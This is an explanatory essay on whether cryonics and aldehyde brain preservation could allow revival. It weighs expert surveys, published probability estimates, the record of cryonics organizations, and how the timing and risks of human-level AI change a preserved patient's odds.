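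The drawback of aldehyde preservation is that simple rewarming could never revive the patient, because it would leave the fixative's chemical links in place. Supporters of conventional cryopreservation want to keep revival by rewarming possible. McKenzie replies that simple rewarming is unlikely to work for anyone preserved in the next few decades, and that a machine able to repair other molecular damage could presumably undo the links too. Of the specialists who answered, 57% thought molecular nanotechnology would very likely be compatible with the aldehyde method, and 38% thought the same of conventional cryopreservation. McKenzie works for Sparks Brain Preservation, which sells aldehyde preservation, and he discloses this as a major conflict of interest.

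For someone who dies within the next month, the specialists gave an average probability of 38% that present methods would lose the necessary information even if everything went perfectly. They put the risk of dying too far from a provider at 36% and the risk of a badly performed procedure at 35%. These risks overlap, so multiplying them would give a misleading overall figure.

Delay is a large part of the problem. The prize-winning methods work best when technicians start on an anesthetized animal whose heart is still beating, but a cryonics team has to wait for legal death. McKenzie and colleagues asked how long after the heart stops even perfect technology would be unable to trace at least 95% of the synapses in a cooled brain. Most respondents thought this would become 50% likely between a few hours and five days after the heart stops. Blood vessels may become blocked sooner, and then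 the preservatives can't reach the tissue. Changing the law to let teams start earlier might therefore help patients more than AI arriving a decade sooner would.

### Whether the preserved structures hold memories

Good structural preservation helps only if the structures contain what makes the patient a particular person. In *The Iceman*, a profile of Ettinger, the historian Jill Lepore writes that laboratory scientists generally don't expect the dead to awaken, and that even if someone repaired the frozen cells, the result would be a cadaver. An advocate could reply that doctors already restart hearts, and that a complete enough repair should leave a working body. Sceptics who say that nobody knows which structures must survive are harder to answer.

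The survey of neuroscientists partly supports them. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of synapses. But they reached no consensus on what level of detail someone would have to record to read a memory. While 46% agreed that a complete snapshot of a brain's structure, including its molecules, would be enough in principle to read out one specific memory, 32% disagreed. Many thought that reading a memory would also require measurements of the brain's changing activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the situation with genetics. Researchers know which groups of three DNA letters stand for which building blocks of proteins, but nobody has found the equivalent for memory.

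Supporters reply that memories clearly leave physical traces. In 2012, researchers labelled the neurons that were active while a mouse formed a memory, then used light to reactivate them and make the mouse recall it. Later experiments erased memories, created false ones and linked separate ones together. Merkle concludes that ordinary damage is unlikely to remove every sign of what a synapse was like. A typical synapse takes up about a cubic micron, enough space for more than a billion atoms even if 99% of it were empty, and synapses remain recognizable under a microscope for days after the heart stops.

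There is also strong evidence that long-term memory doesn't depend on continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* cites surgical patients whom doctors cool until their brains have no electrical activity, and avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold. Both groups can recover with their long-term memories and personalities intact. These cases don't show that memory survives toxic cryoprotectants, a chemical fixative or hours without blood flow, because none of the patients went through any of these.

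In the closest test, roundworms (*C. elegans*) that had learned a behavior still showed it after vitrification and revival. Radomski and Vita-More, one of whom carried out the experiment, report that nobody has independently repeated it and that the worm has about 300 neurons.

Supporters can also argue that preserving memories doesn't require understanding how memory works, just as someone can copy a whole computer disk and save the photographs on it without knowing how the files encode them. The comparison is weak because present methods don't keep everything. Each of them changes the brain's chemistry, and conventional cryopreservation may also distort its shape. The sceptics are right if even one of these changes destroys something memory depends on.

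Experiments could narrow the disagreement. One specialist said that only a demonstration in mammals that memories survive when the connections do would be convincing. Researchers might train animals, preserve their brains, and see whether someone who doesn't know what each animal learned can work it out from the brain's structure. AI could help greatly with reading that structure. The sceptics' case would be considerably weaker if this worked, but a failure might mean only that present methods of reading are too crude.

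### What physicians think

Doctors are less confident than neuroscientists. For *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform for verified health professionals. Of these, 150 were primary care physicians and 184 were specialists, such as neurologists, psychiatrists and anesthesiologists.

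The physicians read about an elderly patient with a healthy mind whom a team had preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest. Scans and biopsies showed that the brain's structure was intact down to the synapses, including the positions of key molecules. The physicians estimated the chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information behind memory and personality, so that revival might be possible even in the distant future. Their median answer was 25.5%. When asked more generally, 28% found it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47% found it implausible.

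The 25.5% estimate applies to preservation better than anyone has demonstrated in a whole human brain. A physician who gave that answer would presumably give a lower one for a typical cryonics patient. The estimate also leaves out the chance that anyone will ever build the revival technology, since physicians were asked only whether revival might be possible.

The survey invitation mentioned preservation after death, so doctors interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part. Most physicians are also not experts on how the brain stores memories. Respondents who knew more about preservation gave somewhat higher estimates, perhaps because the evidence had persuaded them or because people who already like the idea read more about it.

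Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds* points out that all three of the survey's authors have ties to the field. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston advises the Brain Preservation Foundation, Andrew McKenzie works for Sparks Brain Preservation, and Emil Kendziorra is chief executive of the cryonics provider Tomorrow Bio and owns shares in it. They wrote the questions and the background text that respondents read first. They argue that the low median and the opposition to several proposals show that doctors were not simply agreeing with them. That is a fair point, but a more neutral text might still have produced a lower figure.

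Gizmodo also reports a median of 72% among neurosurgeons. This conflicts with the paper, which gives medians of roughly 20% to 30% across specialties and says the groups were too small to compare reliably.

The same physicians were more willing to help with preservation than to predict its success. About 71% would allow doctors to prescribe an anti-clotting drug to a dying patient solely to improve preservation. For patients who had chosen medically assisted dying, 44% thought it should be legal to begin preservation after the patient was unconscious but before the heart stopped, and 29% disagreed. As far as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know, no country allows this.

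## How the date of AI changes the odds for a preserved person

The date of human-level AI affects a preserved person mainly by changing how long they must stay in storage. Someone preserved in 2030 has to stay cold for 30 years if revival becomes possible in 2060, and for 86 years if it becomes possible in 2116. The date also affects who will need preservation, since early AI might produce medicine that keeps today's young people alive. It may also affect the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, which patients in storage would probably not survive.

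### Published odds

Estimates of the chance that every step will succeed range from less than 0.1% to Merkle's 85% or more. The largest risk Merkle counts in *Will Cryonics Work?* is dementia, which he thinks has roughly a 10% chance of destroying a patient's memories before death. If his assumptions about preservation, civilization and nanotechnology have a 40% chance of all holding, his 85% falls to 34%.

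In 1989 the physician Steven Harris published an article with the same title, *Will Cryonics Work?*, in the magazine *Cryonics*. He multiplied thirteen probabilities, starting with the chance that personal identity is purely physical and ending with the chance that a future society allows revival. He defined success as a revived person who had at least half of the patient's memories and felt like the same person. His optimistic values gave a 15% chance of success and his pessimistic ones 0.23%. He noted that even if every step had a 95% chance, the overall chance would be only 51%. In an appendix to the article, the computer scientist Michael Perry kept many of Harris's values but reached 13% to 77%.

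In *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011), Jeff Kaufman, a contributor to LessWrong, listed 31 ways cryonics could fail. For each one, he estimated the chance that it would happen if none of the earlier ones had. Together, these estimates gave a 1 in 567 chance of success. Four of the 31 entries are labeled "other", and without them his answer would have been nearly four times as high. For a follow-up, *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, he and five companions worked through a similar list. The companions' estimates of success ranged from 2% to 65%, while his own had fallen to 1 in 1,500.

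*Fwd: Cryonics Chances* (Clark, 2024) reproduces a post by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked his online followers for the chance of each of eight steps, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and then for the overall chance. The respondents' median estimate of the overall chance was 0.063%.

Metaculus forecasters were more hopeful. In *What is the probability of cryonics working?* (about 2023), Max More, a former head of Alcor, reported that 436 forecasters together gave a 5.8% chance that someone preserved that day would wake up with mind and memories essentially intact. Their figure had been about 30% in 2021.

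| Source | Chance of revival |
|---|---|
| Merkle | 85% or more, if his assumptions hold |
| Perry, 1989 | 13% to 77% |
| Kaufman's five companions | 2% to 65% |
| Harris, 1989 | 0.23% to 15% |
| Metaculus, about 2023 | 5.8% |
| Kaufman | 0.18% in 2011, later 0.07% |
| Respondents to Hanson's polls, 2024 | median 0.063% |

### Which steps cause the disagreement

Harris and Perry largely agreed about the technology. The chance that all the technical steps succeed is 29% to 81% with Harris's values and 34% to 89% with Perry's. They disagreed about the social steps, such as whether the cryonics organization survives, whether storage stays legal and whether anyone pays for revival. Harris treated these as separate risks and got a combined chance of success of 0.8% to 18%. Perry thought they would mostly succeed or fail together, because a society with many cryonicists would protect the organizations,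 keep storage legal and pay for revival.

In Perry's view, most of this depended on whether researchers developed reversible suspended animation for brains, which would prove that a preserved person could live again. Let s be the chance that a patient stays in storage for twenty years, and v the chance that researchers succeed within that time. Let y be the chance of a good social outcome if they do, and z the chance if they don't. The total for the social steps is

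s × [v × y + (1 − v) × z]

Perry's optimistic values of 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.50 give 86%. But the twenty years ended in 2009, and nobody had reversibly preserved a whole brain by then. For a patient still in storage at that point, only z matters, and Perry put it between 1% and 50%. Combining that range with his technical estimates gives an overall chance between 0.3% and 45%.

Kaufman's group disagreed most about whether present methods preserve enough of the brain. One companion put the chance that they would fail, even when perfectly performed, at zero, and Kaufman put it at 95%. He became more pessimistic after reading a neuroscientist's argument that distorted membranes lose much of the information about synapse strength. With the group's next-highest answer, 60%, his overall odds would have been about 1 in 190. That is still far below everyone else's, because he was also unusually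 doubtful that the companies would survive, that anyone would develop the technology to read a brain, and that anyone would want to pay to read his.

Respondents to Hanson's polls doubted storage most. Their median estimate was a 2.7% chance that an organization and its successors would keep the patient frozen for long enough, compared with an 8.5% chance that freezing would save enough information.

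Hanson's account of four other steps seems to contain a mistake. He gives median failure rates of about 69% for dying in suitable circumstances, 69% for getting a competent preservation, 72% for an advanced civilization arising and 81% for its choosing to revive anyone. With those rates, the medians multiply to about 0.001%, but he reports 0.099%. If the figures are really success rates, the product is about 0.06%, which is much closer. But then better information couldn't double people's estimates for each of the four steps, as he suggests, because doubling 69% would exceed 100%.

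### Does splitting the claim into steps bias the answer?

Several of Kaufman's readers objected to his method. In the discussion of *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, one pointed out that adding steps can only lower the result. If people won't give any step more than 99%, a hundred-step process can't be rated above 37%, even if it nearly always works. A reader of the follow-up called the long list a trick, because someone who wanted the opposite answer could group all the failures into one or two categories and list dozens of separate ways to succeed.

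Defenders of splitting reply that people are too optimistic about plans with many parts, and that thinking about each part corrects this. Psychologists have found this tendency even in experts, as More agrees. Readers of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* discussed a 1978 experiment led by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in which people estimated how likely each of several causes was to stop a car from starting. When the researchers left major causes off the list, even experienced mechanics gave too little of the missing probability to "other". A short list can therefore make failure look too unlikely. But as one reader pointed out, nobody compared the answers with how often cars actually fail for each reason, so the experiment can't show how long a list should be.

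Conditional questions, which Kaufman and Hanson both used, avoid counting the same danger twice. They don't correct for people's reluctance to answer 99.9%, or for a list that leaves out a route to success. Kaufman's list covers only revival by emulation, because he thinks repairing the body is too unlikely to affect the result. Suppose emulation and repair each have a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% if they are independent, and 30% if both depend on the same unsolved problem.

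In More's view, any such total probably doesn't mean much. He thinks only one of Harris's thirteen probabilities, the chance of reaching the patient in time, could ever be estimated by counting cases. Most of the others concern events that will happen once or not at all, and they depend partly on what patients and organizations decide to do. He would use the list to find weak points and work on them.

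More is right that the totals can't show whether the chance is 1% or 10%. But multiplying the probabilities of the steps can still show how much the total changes when one of them changes, which is what we need to judge how much the date of AI matters.

### How the date enters through storage

If a patient has the same risk r of being lost each year, the chance of lasting n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. The table assumes that someone is preserved in 2030 and that revival becomes possible ten years after human-level AI.

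| Human-level AI arrives | Revival possible | Years in storage | Still stored, 1% yearly risk | Still stored, 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2060 | 30 | 74% | 55% |
| 2106 | 2116 | 86 | 42% | 18% |

Since nobody knows when AI will arrive, the patient's chance is an average over the possible dates. LEAP's median forecasts amount to a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, another 20% by 2065 and another 20% by 2100. Suppose that these three groups of dates center on 2045, 2058 and 2083. With ten more years for revival and a 1% yearly risk, the chance that AI arrives this century and the patient is still in storage when revival becomes possible is

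0.40 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.53 ≈ 55%

This figure combines p₂, the chance that storage lasts, and p₃, the chance that AI arrives. The two are hard to estimate separately because the later AI arrives, the longer storage must last. With a 2% yearly risk, the combined figure falls to 39%. If all the dates moved ten years earlier, the first figure would rise to 61% and the second to 48%.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk makes long storage look somewhat better. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%, which averages 2%. A patient has a 65% chance of lasting 86 years in the first case and 5% in the second. The average chance is 35%, nearly twice the 18% that a known risk of 2% would give.

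### What the record of cryonics organizations shows

A longer wait for AI adds little risk of physical decay in liquid nitrogen. Merkle calculates that natural background radiation would take about 6,000 years to deliver a dose that would kill a living person. Harris reports that, as of 1989, no organization that kept its patients indoors in large vacuum-insulated tanks under constant watch had lost a patient to mechanical failure. When such a tank loses its vacuum, the contents warm slowly, so the staff have time to act.

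Some cryonics organizations have failed, however. Harris reports that Cryonic Interment, a Californian company, collapsed in the mid-1970s because of poor management, losing at least a dozen patients. A reader of *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* cites another example, the Cryonics Society of France, the largest such group outside the United States in the late 1960s. Nearly all its officers later died without being preserved.

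Alcor has existed since 1972 and the Cryonics Institute, another American organization, since 1976. Together with Cryonic Interment's few years, that makes about 110 years of operation with one collapse, a failure rate of roughly 0.9% a year. Because the estimate rests on a single collapse, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.02% to 5%. The count leaves out smaller early groups, some of which failed, so the true rate for the period was probably higher. But a company can fail without its patients being lost, because organizations have taken over one another's patients before.

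Yearly risks of 1% and 2% are therefore reasonable guesses, but the record is too short to choose between them. Perry's estimate that a patient had a 75% to 95% chance of staying in storage for twenty years implies a risk of 0.3% to 1.4% a year. Kaufman's 20% chance of lasting until revival implies about 1.9% a year over 86 years. The 2.7% in Hanson's polls implies about 4% a year over the same period, or 1% a year over 360 years, so his respondents may have been thinking of a much longer wait.

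The risk may also change over time. More expects organizations to get stronger. Harris worried that success would attract large rivals, and that the money set aside for patients would attract managers who cared mainly about their salaries. He calculated that an organization with a hundred whole-body patients would hold more than $10 million. If AI produced treatments for aging long before it produced revival, few people would then sign up, and organizations might have to care for their patients for decades without new members' fees.

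Hanson proposes chemical fixation as a solution. If fixed brains could be stored near room temperature, they would no longer depend on an organization that might fail, and people could bury them or hide them in permafrost. He supposes that fixation would lower the chance of saving enough information from 8.5% to 5% but raise the chance of lasting long enough from 2.7% to 50%. Together, these changes would make success about 11 times as likely.

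Clark, who also favors fixation, admits he doesn't know whether fixed tissue would stay as stable over centuries as frozen tissue. He adds that a part of the brain the fixative fails to reach is in much greater danger than a part the cryoprotectant misses, which at least still freezes. Keeping a fixed brain cold would reduce both problems, but its preservation would again depend partly on an organization.

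### Who would need preservation

According to the window argument, cryonics is useful only if AI arrives neither too early nor too late. If it arrives soon, its medicine may save people before they need preservation. If it arrives very late, storage may fail first.

The table applies this to two people alive in 2026, one aged 30 and one aged 80. It assumes that a single advance brings a cure for aging and revival, and that the storage risk is 1% a year. The chances of dying before the advance are rough estimates based on current death rates in rich countries. If the advance doesn't come first, the younger person dies in about 2080 and the older in about 2035.

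| Year of the advance | Aged 30: dies first | Aged 30: dies first and is still in storage | Aged 80: dies first | Aged 80: dies first and is still in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 3% | 3% | 80% | 75% |
| 2060 | 15% | 14% | 100% | 78% |
| 2116 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 44% |
| 2300 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 7% |

Arranging preservation makes little difference for the younger person if the advance comes by 2040, because they have a 97% chance of being alive to benefit from it. It would make the most difference if the advance came some decades after 2080. The older person is likely to need preservation whenever the advance comes, and storage is most likely to last long enough if it comes within the next few decades.

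Leaving aside the danger of a catastrophe, the younger person should still hope for early AI, because being alive when the medicine arrives is much better than relying on preservation. The table shows only how useful the arrangement is as insurance, and it overstates the protection for both people because it leaves out bad preservation and every later step. A cure for aging might also come well before revival, in which case the living would benefit at once while patients already in storage would have to wait.

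Waiting has one advantage for the young. Harris thought nearly all his probabilities would improve if he were preserved 75 years later, because methods would be better and he could deal with the intervening social problems while alive. More makes the same argument and adds that an organization would have less time to fail.

### Why Hanson expects a late date

In the discussion of *Cryonics Chances*, Hanson himself expects AGI to take more than seventy years, which puzzled one of his readers. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gives a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI and says he is pretty sure it won't come within thirty years. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he had put it at least a century away.

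One reason is his own experience in 1983, when impressive demonstrations persuaded him that human-level AI was near, and he left graduate school to spend nine years in AI research. He now thinks such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how much remains to be done. He prefers to watch how much the world pays for AI compared with human labor, a share that he said was very low and rising very slowly. He wrote this when GPT-3 and DALL-E were making the news. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has since passed $100 billion a year, which is only about 0.1% of world output but has grown quickly.

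His other reason is population. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. He expects falling birth rates to shrink the population from about thirty years after he wrote, and the economy with it. Suppose the economy doubles every D years until then and halves every H years afterwards. The decline would go on forever, but all the output it ever produced would add up to only as much as continued growth would have produced in T years. Setting the two totals equal gives 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, or

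T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

With a doubling time of 24 years and a halving time of 60 years, the period of decline would add about 43 years' worth of innovation. Together with the thirty years of growth before it, that leaves about 73 years' worth, followed by a pause that could last centuries. Other halving times give totals between 58 and 92 years. Hanson thinks it will be hard to build human-level AI before the pause.

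This argument is a reason to doubt the eighty-year claim, but it depends on AI research slowing down with the economy. Work on AI has grown much faster than the economy, and companies could keep moving people and money into it after the population begins to fall. AI that does part of the research would also partly make up for having fewer scientists, even before it reached human level.

A person preserved in 2030 who has to wait until 2150 would spend 120 years in storage. The chance of surviving that long is 30% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 9% if it is 2%. If AI arrived in 2400, after Hanson's deadline, the chance would be about 2% even at the lower risk. These odds make his enthusiasm for storage near room temperature easier to understand. His puzzled reader concluded instead that money will still matter in seventy years and that patients should choose an organization with a fund for their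 care and revival.

Hanson expects rapid change once human-level AI exists. Factories run by AI could build more factories and more AI, so the economy might double every few months. He also thinks brain emulations are slightly more likely than language models to be the first machines to reach human level. If emulations do come first, human-level AI and a method of revival could arrive together.

### The risk from AI itself

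AI might also destroy preserved patients instead of helping to revive them. In the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or to a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. The mean was about 18%, because some researchers gave much higher answers.

If such an outcome means that nobody is ever revived, it lowers a patient's chance of revival by the same proportion, to 90% or 82% of what it would otherwise be. This risk belongs in p₄, the chance that human-level AI leads to a revival technology. Patients might also be lost in a lesser disaster that humanity survives, such as a war over AI. In 1989, Harris included a similar danger in his estimate, giving humanity and its stored patients a 20% to 50% chance of surviving the development of nanotechnology, which he also expected to make revival possible.

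The chance of catastrophe makes it unclear whether short timelines are good for cryonics. Early AI shortens storage, but it may leave less time to make the technology safe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 18% if AI arrives on schedule, and the risk of storage failing is 1% a year. A ten-year delay reduces a stored patient's chance of lasting until revival by about 10%, so it would have to cut the risk of catastrophe to about 9% to compensate. A twenty-year delay would slightly lower the patient's overall chances even if it removed the risk of catastrophe completely. With a storage risk of only 0.2% a year, a ten-year delay would improve those chances if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 18% to 16%. People who trust their storage therefore have more reason to favor a delay.

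Nectome sells aldehyde-based preservation, so it has a commercial interest in what AI means for its customers. It has paid for writing on this question, and the argument made there covers four possible futures.

- If AI soon brings a golden age, preservation saves people who would otherwise die just before it, though many young people won't need it.
- If AI kills everyone, preserved people die too, and preservation is at most a way of expressing care for them.
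- If AI progress stalls, the ordinary arguments for and against cryonics apply.
- If the future is a confusing mixture of these, brains that don't need constant refrigeration have a better chance of surviving the disruption.

The first and last points are reasonable. But the argument mostly assumes that the company's method preserves what matters about a person.

A rough calculation shows how much the date matters when it is combined with the other steps. Take the biostasis specialists' average chance of 62% that a perfectly performed preservation keeps the necessary information, the 55% found above for AI and storage, and a 10% risk of catastrophe. Suppose, as a pure guess, that there is a 50% chance of somebody developing revival and using it on the patient if all goes well until then. The result is

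0.62 × 0.55 × 0.90 × 0.50 ≈ 15%

With the physicians' median estimate of 25.5% for preservation and an 18% risk of catastrophe, the patient's chance of revival is about 6%. If human-level AI were certain to arrive in 2040, the chance would rise to about 9% using the physicians' estimate and about 23% using the specialists'. Certainty about early AI would therefore raise the patient's chance by about half, while using the specialists' estimate of preservation instead of the physicians' would more than double it.

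### Does preservation reduce the pressure to hurry?

Some people want AI as soon as possible because they expect it to save them or their families from dying. Supporters of preservation, including Nectome in a case it paid for, argue that reliable preservation would let these people wait, giving them less reason to take risks to get AI sooner.

Nick Bostrom's 2026 model of when to develop superintelligence shows how strong the motive to hurry could be. He assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would live about 1,400 years if it went well. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it gives a longer expected life than never building it whenever

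(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That figure assumes that only the expected years of people now alive count. Anyone who also cares about future generations, or who values the thousandth year of a life less than the thirtieth, should accept much less risk.

If preserved people have a chance c of being revived in a world that never builds superintelligence, and would then live just as long, the right-hand side of the comparison becomes 40 + 1,400 × c. A 5% chance of revival lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 92%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 47%.

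The more practical choice is between building superintelligence now and building it later. Suppose a twenty-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. A 30-year-old has about a 97% chance of living through the delay, and so an 87% chance of surviving it and avoiding a catastrophe, compared with 80% without a delay. That person should want to wait even without preservation. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of living another twenty years would have only about a 5% chance of benefiting from superintelligence after the delay. Preservation would need about an 88% chance of success to raise that to the 80% chance the 80-year-old would have without a delay.

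The argument is therefore sound in principle but weak given the current odds. It is weakest for the old and the sick, who have the most reason to hurry. It also depends on many people trusting preservation, and few people do.
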